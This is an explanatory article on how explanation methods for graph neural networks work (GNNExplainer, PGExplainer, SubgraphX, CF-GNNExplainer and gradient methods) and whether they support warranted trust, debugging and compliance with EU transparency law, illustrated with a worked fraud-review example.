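# Explaining Graph Neural Networks: What Explanations Contribute to Trust, Debugging and the Correction of Errors

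## What is a graph neural network, and what counts as an explanation of one?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them. Researchers and companies use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, look for fraud in payment networks and classify papers using the citations between them. A GNN computes its output by passing vectors of numbers along the links over several rounds, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the graph a given output depends on. Explanation methods, or explainers, try to identify the nodes, links or features that a prediction depends on.

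Developers hope such explanations will help them judge when to trust a model, find its faults and fix them. This raises three questions: whether an explanation is true to the model, whether people can use it, and whether acting on it improves the model. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

### Graphs and the predictions made on them

A graph consists of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describes it, and edges may have them too. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) represents an attributed graph as a triple (V, E, X), where V is the set of nodes, E is the set of edges and X is a table with one row of features per node. For a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016)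 uses a citation network called Cora, which has 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record which words occur in it.

GNNs make predictions at three levels. Node prediction assigns a label to each node. Kipf and Welling's network, for example, assigned each paper in Cora to one of seven classes after training on the labels of only 20 papers per class. Edge prediction scores a pair of nodes, for instance by how likely they are to be linked. Whole-graph prediction gives one output for the entire graph. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) predicted 13 properties for each of about 130,000 small organic molecules. The level of prediction determines what needs explaining, such as why one paper was assigned to a particular class or why a whole molecule was classified as toxic.

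### Message passing

Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier models follow a single scheme, which they named message passing. Every node starts with a state equal to its features. In each round, or layer, the neighbours of a node send it messages, and the node combines these and updates its own state. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, write one layer in a form that makes the main architectures easy to compare:

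$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the state of node v after l layers, and N(v) is the set of its neighbours. The function ψ turns the states of sender and receiver into a message, and the coefficient $c_{uv}$ sets how much that message counts. The symbol ⊕ stands for an operation, such as a sum, mean or maximum, that must ignore the order of the messages because the nodes of a graph have no order. The function φ then computes the new state. Training sets the weights inside these functions, and every node shares them. For node prediction, a classifier takes the node's final state as input. For whole-graph prediction, a readout function first pools the final states of all nodes into one vector, often by adding them up.

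Three architectures recur throughout the literature on explanation, and for present purposes they differ mainly in the coefficient.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling normalises by degree, the number of edges at a node, using the coefficient $c_{uv} = 1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$. Each degree d counts an extra edge from the node to itself, which is added so that the node's own state enters the sum. A message counts for less when the node at either end has many edges. In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) write the GCN more simply as a plain average over a node and its neighbours.

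Xu and colleagues' graph isomorphism network (GIN) sets every coefficient to 1. It adds up the neighbours' states, adds the node's own state times (1 + ε), where ε is a fixed or learned number, and passes the total through a small neural network. They preferred a sum because it preserves more information than a mean, which captures proportions but loses counts. For example, {1, 0} and {1, 1, 0, 0} both have a mean of 0.5, but their sums are 1 and 2.

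*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), in which the coefficients depend on the node states. A small learned function scores each neighbour, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Veličković and colleagues suggested that inspecting these weights might help people interpret the model. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, objected that an edge has the same weight for every node's prediction, although it may be essential to one prediction and irrelevant to another. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, add that the weights can rescale messages instead of filtering them, in which case a low weight does not mean that the edge is unimportant.

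The choice of aggregation limits which explanations can be true of a model. If a layer only averages over neighbours, an explanation that cites the number of suspicious neighbours is false of that layer, because averaging discards the number. More broadly, Xu and colleagues proved that no network of this family can distinguish two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test fails to separate. The test is a classical procedure that compares graphs by repeatedly relabelling their nodes. Bahi notes that such networks fall short on tasks that depend on counting rings or cliques (groups of nodes that all link to one another). An explainer may well outline a ring in a molecule, and a chemist will read it as a ring, even though the model detected only atoms with certain kinds of neighbour.

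### The k-hop neighbourhood

After one layer, a node's state depends on its own features and those of its direct neighbours. In the second layer, those neighbours' states already contain information from their own neighbours, so each layer extends the reach by one step, or hop. *AGL* (2020), a paper on an industrial system for training GNNs, proves that the k-hop neighbourhood of a node contains the "sufficient and necessary information" for a k-layer network to compute that node's state. The proof is by induction, since with zero layers the state is the node's own features, and each further layer uses only the previous states of the node and its direct neighbours.

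An explainer can ignore everything outside the neighbourhood, because none of it affects the prediction. Ying and colleagues built their method on this observation. But the neighbourhood can be very large. Its size grows roughly as the average degree raised to the power of the number of layers (*Online Continual Graph Learning*, 2025), so with ten links per node and four layers it contains on the order of 10,000 nodes. In ogbn-products, a standard benchmark graph, a node has on average about 600,000 others within four hops, a quarter of the whole graph, according to *Decoupling the Depth and Scope of Graph Neural Networks* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper argues that most of these are barely relevant to the node, and proposes cutting out a small subgraph around each node and running a deeper network on that alone. This limits the number of inputs, though the nodes inside the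 subgraph exchange messages several times.

A GNN's decisions are hard to interpret for reasons beyond size. Each layer merges the messages it receives and passes the result through a nonlinear function, so the final state does not show what each neighbour contributed. The same node can also influence the result along several paths. Edges can matter jointly as well. Ying and colleagues describe an edge that is important only when another path exists that closes a cycle, so a score for that edge alone cannot capture its role. Testing every combination of edges is impractical, because a neighbourhood with only 30 edges has over a billion subsets of them.

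### A worked example: four reviews

Suppose a review site wants to find fraudulent reviews. Each review is a node, edges join related reviews, and each node has one feature, a suspicion score. Review t is fraudulent and has a score of 1. Its three neighbours a, b and c have scores of 1, 0 and 0. A one-layer model averages all four scores, (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, and outputs "benign" for any average below 0.6, so it wrongly classifies t as benign.

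This is the GCN in the averaging form of Xu and colleagues, with its learned weight set to 1. The choice of weighting can change the classification. If a, b and c are linked only to t, the original coefficients of Kipf and Welling give t's own score a weight of 0.25 and a's score a weight of about 0.354. The total is then 0.604, and the same review is classified as fraudulent. The example uses the plain average because it is easier to follow.

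The mistake is realistic. Fraudsters disguise themselves by connecting to legitimate nodes, as Bahi describes, and the smoothing that helps a GNN on other graphs then erases the signal that distinguishes them.

One way to explain why the model output "benign" is to give an *explanation subgraph*, the set of nodes, edges or features that an explainer marks as important for the prediction. Ying and colleagues ask for a small subgraph of the neighbourhood and a small subset of the node features. "Important" can mean either that the marked part is enough to produce the prediction without the rest, or that the prediction changes when the marked part is removed. The candidates for review t compare as follows.

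| Edges marked | Score if only these edges remain | Score if these edges are gone |
|---|---|---|
| t–a | 1.00, fraudulent | 0.33, benign |
| t–b | 0.50, benign | 0.67, fraudulent |
| t–c | 0.50, benign | 0.67, fraudulent |
| t–b and t–c | 0.33, benign | 1.00, fraudulent |

The edge to a does not explain the output "benign", because it pushed the score the other way. The last three rows all pass on both readings, so if we chose the smallest explanation, we would pick t–b or t–c alone. That would be misleading because, with a present, one clean neighbour lowers the average only to 0.67, and it took both b and c to reach 0.5. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. A search for the smallest subgraph that could yield the prediction may return one that does not reflect how the model made that prediction.

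A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a small change to the input graph that would change the prediction. In this example, deleting either the edge between t and b or the edge between t and c is enough. Leaving every edge in place and raising c's score from 0 to 0.4 also works, because it lifts the average to exactly 0.6. Counterfactuals are often not unique, so the one a person gets depends on which changes the explainer allows. A counterfactual also does not repair the model. Deleting the edge to b gives the right answer for t, but the model still averages, and it will fail on the next review that has the same kind of neighbourhood.

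All of these figures assume that deleting an edge removes the neighbour from the average, so the divisor shrinks from four to three. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish this from setting the edge's message to zero while leaving the coefficients unchanged. Under the second procedure, removing t–b changes nothing, because b's message was already 0 and the divisor stays at four. The two procedures always give the same result in a GIN, which uses a plain sum, but they can give different results in GCN and GAT models.

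### Kinds of explanation

The explanations of t so far are *local*, meaning that they concern one prediction. A *global* explanation concerns the model's general behaviour, or its behaviour on a whole class of inputs. For the review model, a global explanation could be that the output is "fraudulent" when at least 60 per cent of a neighbourhood, including the review itself, looks suspicious. This rule implies that a lone suspicious review can escape detection with a single clean link, which the explanation for t does not show. Global explanations of GNNs remain rarer than local ones. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) lists just one global method, XGNN, which generates graph patterns typical of a class, and *GCFX* (2026) cites only one earlier method for global counterfactuals.

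A *post-hoc* explanation is computed after a model has been trained. The table above shows one, made by deleting edges and rerunning the average. A *self-explainable* GNN has the explanation built in, because it first selects a subgraph and then predicts from it. For example, a self-explainable review model might learn to drop b and c before averaging. The selected subgraph therefore seems guaranteed to explain the prediction. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested whether several such models meet this implicit guarantee and found limitations in both the models and the measures available for checking them.

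*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Researchers estimate it with fidelity scores, which measure how the output changes when the explanation is removed from the input or is the only part kept. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation matches what people expect or have annotated. Suppose an explainer marks the edge between t and its suspicious neighbour a. A fraud analyst who knows that t is fraudulent may find this convincing, but it is a false account of why the model's output was "benign". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which drew this distinction for NLP models, warns against conflating the two. Where an explanation carries legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind, because it gives people no reason to check it.

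A *shortcut* is a pattern that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. If the review site had collected its data before fraudsters learned to link to honest reviews, a review with clean neighbours in those data would almost always be honest. A model trained on them could score well by relying on the neighbourhood, until the fraudsters adapted. A faithful explanation of the output for t would identify b and c, but judging whether clean neighbours are good evidence of honesty requires someone who knows how fraudsters behave.

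## Why are explanations expected to bring trust and better models?

People who know how fraudsters behave can judge a fraud-detection model's reasons only if they can see them. This is the core of the case for explaining GNNs, most of which Ying and colleagues set out in 2019 when they introduced GNNExplainer, an explainer meant to work for any GNN. They argued that explanations can increase trust in a model, make it more transparent where its decisions raise questions of fairness, privacy or safety, and let practitioners find and correct systematic mistakes before the model goes into use.

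Later surveys make the same connection. The 2020 survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* argued that people cannot fully trust models they do not understand, which keeps those models out of critical applications. Bahi lists explainability with robustness, fairness and distribution shift (a change in the data between training and use) as "the constraints that decide adoption".

These are statements of what explanations ought to do. Ying and colleagues tested only whether GNNExplainer could find the patterns behind a model's predictions. They planted small patterns that determined the node labels in artificial graphs, and GNNExplainer identified these patterns up to 43 per cent more accurately than the alternatives they compared. On real data, it picked out rings and nitro groups (NO₂) in molecules and star-shaped discussions on Reddit. They did not test whether seeing the nitro group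 would help a chemist rely on the model more wisely or fix it.

### Trust, transparency and error correction

Explanations are expected to build trust among people who act on predictions, such as an analyst deciding whether to freeze an account. Ying and colleagues give the example of an imaginary social network in which a GNN predicts that someone will play basketball. The explanation shows that many friends in one part of the person's social circle enjoy ball games. A user who finds this sensible has a reason, beyond the label "Basketball" itself, to accept the prediction.

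Transparency matters to people such as auditors, regulators and applicants turned down by a bank, who may never use the model but have to answer for it or live with its decisions. It succeeds if they can find out what a decision was based on and contest it. This doesn't require anyone to trust the model, and a good audit may lead to its withdrawal.

Explanations could help developers correct errors that ordinary testing misses. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same shortcuts. A review model that relies on clean neighbours would pass such a test, but an explanation could expose the shortcut before fraudsters exploit it. The word "systematic" in the claim by Ying and colleagues matters because the same bad reason behind hundreds of mistakes points to a cause, while one odd mistake gives developers little to work with.

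### Warranted trust

More trust is a poor goal on its own, since a persuasive explanation of a bad model would also increase trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) proposes a stricter goal, *warranted* trust. It defines trust as accepting some risk from a model's behaviour because you believe the model will keep to a particular "contract", such as classifying reviews correctly or not discriminating by race. The trust is warranted if it results from the model's real ability to keep the contract.

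Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. Suppose the developers of a fraud detection tool secretly halve its accuracy but leave its polished interface unchanged. If analysts trust the tool as much as before, their trust probably came from the interface and was therefore unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that appropriate trust, meaning trust at the right level, need not be warranted. Analysts who rely on an accurate tool because it looks professional are right only by luck, and they will keep relying on it if it deteriorates.

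A good explanation should therefore sometimes lower trust. Jacovi and Miller include distrust of an untrustworthy model among the proper aims of explanation. An analyst who learns from an explanation that a few honest links are enough to hide a fraudulent review should rely on the model less, at least for reviews with many such links. This explanation would be considered a failure in an experiment where success means a rise in reported trust.

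Explanations might also help people trust a model selectively. Jacovi and Miller describe a classifier that is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, as a coin toss would be. Suppose it is right for 90 per cent of applicants with long credit histories and 10 per cent of the others, and the two groups are the same size. An explanation that reveals this pattern makes the model useful without changing its weights, because people can tell when to believe it.

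People can also gain warranted trust in a model from its test results or track record, much as they rely on a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and Miller call this route extrinsic, and it works to the extent that the test cases resemble later ones. Explanations serve the intrinsic route, in which a person understands how the model actually reasons and finds that it matches their own idea of good reasoning, so they must already have such an idea. A toxicologist who sees which atoms a prediction rested on may gain warranted trust or distrust, while a patient who sees the same picture probably gains neither.

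### Four conditions

For an explanation to improve how people use or build a model, several things have to go right:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. A person can read it.
3. The person changes their reliance on the model, or their diagnosis of its fault, in the right direction.
4. If they go on to repair the model, the repair removes the fault.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Review t, for example, is fraudulent, but its two honest neighbours, b and c, pull its average down to 0.5, below the model's cut-off of 0.6.

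Suppose first that the explainer is unfaithful and marks only the link to a, the suspicious neighbour. The analyst infers that this link made t look benign, and so that the model treats suspicious neighbours as a good sign. The developers then give suspicious neighbours more weight as evidence of fraud. This may correct the prediction for t, but the model will still miss fraudulent reviews whose neighbours are all honest, because the developers have not fixed the real cause of the error.

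Now suppose the explainer correctly marks b and c but displays them as two node numbers, each with several hundred learned features. The analyst would know what to do if they knew these were honest reviews, but they cannot tell that from the display.

An analyst who does see that b and c are honest may still draw the wrong conclusion. They may take the two reviews as evidence of t's character and become more confident that t is honest too. Their reliance would then increase when it should decrease, even though the explanation is true and they have understood what it shows.

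Finally, suppose that the analyst gets all of this right and the developers lower the cut-off to 0.5. The model now catches t, but the fraudster can bring the average down to 0.4 by linking t to one more honest review. An honest review with two suspicious neighbours and one clean one also has an average of 0.5, so it now counts as fraudulent. The model still dilutes a review's own score by averaging it with its neighbours' scores, so the lower cut-off changes which reviews are misclassified without removing the cause of the errors.

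Different promised benefits require different parts of the chain. An auditor mainly needs a faithful explanation that they can read. Warranted trust also requires people to adjust their reliance correctly, and error correction requires all four conditions. If each condition held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the rest, all four would hold in only about 41 per cent. Evidence for one condition is also weak evidence for the next. For example, GNNExplainer found planted patterns, which is evidence of faithfulness at most.

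Although the chain requires explanations to be faithful, an unfaithful one surely sometimes helps by prompting a developer to look at the data and notice, for example, a batch of wrong labels. But randomly highlighted edges might have prompted the same search, in which case the explanation itself contributed little. Experiments on people or on repairs therefore need a comparison with random explanations or with no explanation.

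### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and a person facing a particular decision does not know whether the explanation is right in their case. Rudin also disputes that interpretability reduces accuracy. On structured data with meaningful features, simple models such as short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks. In those cases, developers could use a simple model and would have no black box to explain.

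The usual reply is that graphs are a harder case. The important features of a molecule or a payment network lie partly in how its parts are connected, and a rule list can use these patterns only if someone has already worked out which ones to count. Post-hoc methods also work on existing models, which is why Ying and colleagues designed theirs to apply to any GNN. An explanation subgraph is also meant to do less than the stand-in models that Rudin's 90 per cent figure describes. It identifies inputs that mattered but does not reproduce the model's behaviour, so it can be incomplete without being false.

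The reply's claim about accuracy is empirical and will not hold everywhere. Bahi considers it unsettled which fields justify the extra computation of message passing and in which a simpler model would match or beat it. The point about modest claims is weaker than it looks, because an incomplete explanation can mislead too, as the smallest explanation for review t does. However, switching to an interpretable model would not secure trust by itself. Jacovi and Miller note that anyone can follow a small decision tree, but it gives a layperson no grounds for trust if they have no idea what good reasoning about the task looks like.

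Self-explainable GNNs are meant to address part of Rudin's concern by building the explanation into the model, but Christiansen and colleagues found that this did not guarantee a faithful explanation. Rudin's argument seems strongest where a decision affects someone's loan or freedom and a simpler model performs equally well. It is weaker when a GNN ranks molecules for laboratory testing, because the experiment will catch many of the mistakes.

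### What EU law asks for

In the European Union, transparency is partly a legal requirement, because the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the leading case, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer must be able to understand which of their personal data went into the assessment and how. The explanation has to describe the procedure "actually applied", and handing over the algorithm is not enough. In the terms used above, it must be both faithful and readable. This is awkward for GNNs, because a decision about one person may depend on data about their neighbours in the graph.

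The EU's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires "high-risk" systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Much of this supports extrinsic trust, but none of it requires an explanation subgraph.

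The other provision, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk AI system about the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the individual, and the individual considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. These include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

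The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which campaigned for this right, argues that the information must let people challenge a decision effectively. This requires more than faithfulness, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model may not reveal that its output was wrong. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects the right to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the older data protection right.

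As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 kept its original date and took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. But the amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the right to an explanation before December 2027.

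## How are explanations computed?

EU law requires some organisations to explain their decisions but prescribes no method. Review t has only three edges, one to a suspicious neighbour (a) and two to honest ones (b and c), so we can try deleting every combination of them. Real neighbourhoods have too many edges for this, so explainers have to approximate. The approximations differ in how much computation they need and what kinds of errors they make.

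### Gradients

The approach that requires the least computation measures how sensitive the output is to each input. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly, and neural network software already computes gradients during training. The explainer runs the trained model forwards and backwards once and returns a score for every node, feature or edge. In the simplest version described in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023), the score is the squared length of the gradient. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, which keeps only the inputs that increase the output. Grad-CAM combines the gradients at the last layer with the node states there.

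Sensitivity is a poor guide to importance, though. The review model averages four scores, so its gradient is 0.25 for each of them. Sensitivity analysis therefore rates a, b and c as equally important, although a pushed the average up and the other two pulled it down. Kakkad and colleagues also point to saturation, where the output barely changes with an input, so the gradient is close to zero even if that input was decisive. Edges are a further problem because they are either present or absent. Ying and colleagues note that gradients for such inputs can be very large but only over very small intervals, so the gradient at the current graph may be of little use for predicting the effect of removing an edge.

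Integrated gradients deals with saturation by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \tau(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\tau$$

The resulting attributions $\phi_i$ add up to the difference between the output for x and the output for the baseline, so they depend on which baseline someone chooses. With a baseline of four reviews that each have a score of 0, t and a each receive 0.25, and the honest neighbours b and c receive nothing because they don't differ from the baseline. With a baseline of four reviews that each have a score of 1, b and c each receive −0.25, and t and a receive nothing. Both results are mathematically correct, but only the second baseline, in which every review is suspicious, shows why t was classified as benign.

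For an ordinary GNN, software has to approximate the integral from gradients at points along the path. Too few points cause errors that can change the ranking of the inputs, and more points take longer. *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang et al., 2026) removes this error by changing the model. Its network, PolyGIN, replaces the usual nonlinear functions with $z + \theta z^2$, where θ is learned. Each of the network's L blocks then at most doubles the degree of the polynomial that the model computes, so the gradient along the path has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical method, integrates such a polynomial exactly from $2^{L-1}$ points, so a network with three blocks needs only four.

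Feng and colleagues report competitive accuracy and higher fidelity than the methods they compared against. However, the guarantee doesn't cover models with ordinary activation functions, which most GNNs in use have. It also doesn't specify which baseline to use, and the scores cover features and nodes but not edges.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the neighbourhood that preserves the prediction. Its inputs are a trained model and the neighbourhood graph of the node in question. Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction Y:

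$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant because the model no longer changes, so the task reduces to finding the subgraph on which the model is least uncertain. But the model could be very certain of a different label. The version that Ying and colleagues run instead maximises the probability of one chosen label y. If y is the predicted label, the result explains the prediction. A developer can also enter the correct label to see which part of the graph would have led the model to the right answer. For review t, that part would be the edge to a.

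Since there are too many subgraphs to try, GNNExplainer uses a soft mask, which gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1. It stores a number $M_{jk}$ for each edge, converts it into a weight with the sigmoid function σ, and multiplies the adjacency matrix $A_c$, the table that records which nodes are linked, by these weights. With its two penalties written out, it minimises

$$-\log P\big(Y=y \mid G = A_c\odot\sigma(M),\ X_c\big) + \lambda_1\sum_{j,k}\sigma(M_{jk}) + \lambda_2\sum_{j,k}H\big(\sigma(M_{jk})\big)$$

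Gradient descent adjusts M over many steps while the GNN's weights stay fixed. The size penalty, with strength λ₁, favours small explanations. The entropy penalty, with strength λ₂, is largest for an edge weight of 0.5 and so pushes edge weights towards 0 or 1. GNNExplainer then drops the edges with low weights.

The penalties affect which links a user sees. Suppose the review model gives "benign" a probability of $1/(1+e^{10(s-0.6)})$ when the average score is s, and that a lower edge weight also shrinks the neighbour's share of the divisor. Keeping both honest links gives an average of 0.33 and a loss of 0.07, while keeping one gives 0.50 and a loss of 0.31. With a size penalty of 0.1 per edge, the explanation contains both links, because the total is 0.27 with both and 0.41 with one. With a penalty of 0.5, it contains only one, because the totals are then 1.07 and 0.81. Half weight on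 each honest link gives the same average and total size as full weight on one of them, so only the entropy penalty separates these options, and it is lower for full weight on one. The entropy penalty is the same for b and c, so the mask's starting values determine which of them is kept.

GNNExplainer also learns a mask for node features. It replaces masked features with values drawn from the data, because multiplying them by zero would miss cases like b, whose score of 0 misled the model.

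Every new prediction requires a new optimisation, which can get stuck in a poor solution, although Ying and colleagues found that it usually reached a good one. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) had less success in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* when they applied the method to ten separately trained models. On artificial graphs containing either a house-shaped pattern or a ring, it scored 67, where a random ranking of edges scores 50 and a perfect one 100. Users also have to choose how many edges to show. Ying and colleagues used the size of the planted pattern on artificial data and ten edges on real data, where nobody knows the right number.

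### PGExplainer

The numbers that GNNExplainer learns belong to the edges of one graph and are useless for any other. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, learns a function that computes the number for an edge from the nodes at its ends:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i;\, z_j])$$

Here $z_i$ is the final state of node i in the GNN, and MLP is a small neural network with weights Ψ. To explain a prediction for a node, the MLP takes that node's state as a third input. One trained MLP can explain many graphs because Ψ is the same for every edge in every graph, and because node states have the same format everywhere and already summarise each node's surroundings. If the MLP learns to give high scores to the bonds of nitro groups in some molecules, it can also give high scores to similar bonds in a new molecule.

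During training, PGExplainer uses ω to draw random edge weights close to 0 or 1, runs the unchanged GNN on the masked graph, and adjusts Ψ so that the new prediction matches the original. It does this across a collection of graphs, with penalties like those of GNNExplainer. After training, it explains a new graph in a single pass over its edges. Luo and colleagues found that PGExplainer ran up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer and ranked edges up to 24.7 per cent more accurately on whole-graph tasks.

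If b and c have no other links, they end up with identical states, so PGExplainer has to give their edges the same score, which seems better than an arbitrary choice. But Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024) prove in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* that the method's scores for part of a graph depend only on what lies within as many hops as the GNN has layers. This is a handicap when several distant patterns can each produce the same label. For example, a molecule may have a nitro group at one end and an amino group (NH₂) at the other, both of which are associated with mutagenicity, the tendency to cause mutations.

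Training can also go on too long. On the mutagenicity data, Miao and colleagues found that PGExplainer picked good explanations in the first five to ten passes through the data and then got much worse, even as its loss kept falling. They could detect this because they knew which chemical groups to expect. A developer without this knowledge would see only the falling loss and might conclude that the explanations were improving.

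### SubgraphX

Methods that score edges separately can return disconnected fragments. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) argues that connected subgraphs are easier for people to understand, and introduces SubgraphX, a method that searches for them directly. SubgraphX needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It starts from the whole graph, removing one node at a time and keeping the largest connected piece, until the subgraph is small enough. The possible sequences of removals form a tree, which SubgraphX explores with Monte Carlo tree search. This search favours branches that have scored well but still tries ones it has rarely visited.

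The score of a subgraph is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The candidate subgraph $G_i$ counts as one player and each nearby node as another. SubgraphX draws random groups $S_k$ of the other players and averages how much the candidate adds to the model's output f:

$$\phi(G_i) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big[f(S_k\cup\{G_i\}) - f(S_k)\big]$$

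This average can capture joint effects. For example, an edge that matters only when another path closes a cycle receives credit in the groups that contain that path.

A model still needs some input for the nodes left out of a group. SubgraphX sets their features to zero and leaves the edges in place, because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure. In the review example, this is misleading. If we treat t's three neighbours as players and delete the absent ones, the Shapley values for the average score are +0.11 for a and −0.31 each for b and c. If we set the absent ones' features to zero instead, a gets +0.25, while b and c, the two reviews that caused the error, get 0 because their scores were already zero.

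Yuan and colleagues compared computing time on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. They measured fidelity as the drop in the predicted probability when the explanation is removed, so higher is better.

| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.02 seconds, after 362 seconds of training | 0.18 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 seconds | 0.19 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 seconds | 0.55 |
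| SubgraphX, drawing groups from the whole graph | 865.4 seconds | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX, trying every group | over 10 hours | not measured |

The comparison somewhat favours SubgraphX, because its Shapley score rewards subgraphs whose absence changes the output. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer look for parts that are enough to preserve the prediction, which the table doesn't measure. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* points out that SubgraphX is unsuitable for large graphs because its search tree grows exponentially. Since SubgraphX returns only connected subgraphs, it can't present two separate chemical groups as a joint cause without including the atoms between them.

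Two other families are surrogate methods and decomposition methods. Surrogate methods use a simpler model to approximate the GNN around one input. PGM-Explainer, for instance, repeatedly perturbs node features, records the outputs and fits a Bayesian network, which shows how the variables depend on each other. Decomposition methods such as GNN-LRP pass the output score backwards through the layers, dividing it up at each one, which requires access to the model's weights.

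### CF-GNNExplainer

CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, searches for counterfactuals to node predictions by deleting edges. Like GNNExplainer, it adjusts one number per edge, but it rounds these numbers to 0 or 1 before it runs the model, so every candidate is a graph with whole edges. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{dist}$$

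$\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ pushes the model away from its original label only while the prediction stays the same. $\mathcal{L}_{dist}$ counts the deleted edges, and β sets how strongly this term favours restoring them. After a fixed number of rounds, 500 in the main experiments, the method returns the smallest set of deletions that changed the prediction. The running time grows with the number of rounds and the square of the number of nodes in the neighbourhood.

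Users of CF-GNNExplainer don't have to choose the size of the explanation. On three artificial benchmarks, it deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average. For nodes that the model placed in a planted pattern, at least 94 per cent of the explanations removed only edges of that pattern. But it found no counterfactual for 7 per cent of nodes on one benchmark, 21 per cent on another and 39 per cent on the third. Random deletion found one for every node, although on the third benchmark it removed about 500 edges on average. An empty result from CF-GNNExplainer therefore means that the search failed and isn't evidence that the prediction is robust.

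Counterfactuals can also change when the input contains a little noise, according to *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022). RCExplainer tries to prevent this by modelling the GNN's decision boundaries across many graphs, then choosing edges whose removal moves the graph across one of them.

### When several explanations are equally good

For review t, deleting the edge to b or the edge to c gives the same average, (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, and the same new label. The two counterfactuals are equally small, and nothing about the model makes either one better. CF-GNNExplainer returns only one counterfactual, and when it finds two of the same size, it keeps the later one.

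An analyst who reads "without the link to b, this review would count as fraudulent" may conclude that c played no part and investigate b's author but not c's. The statement is true, but b only makes a difference because c is there too. An explanation of this kind shows that b matters and leaves open whether anything else does. Two explainers that name different edges may therefore both be right.

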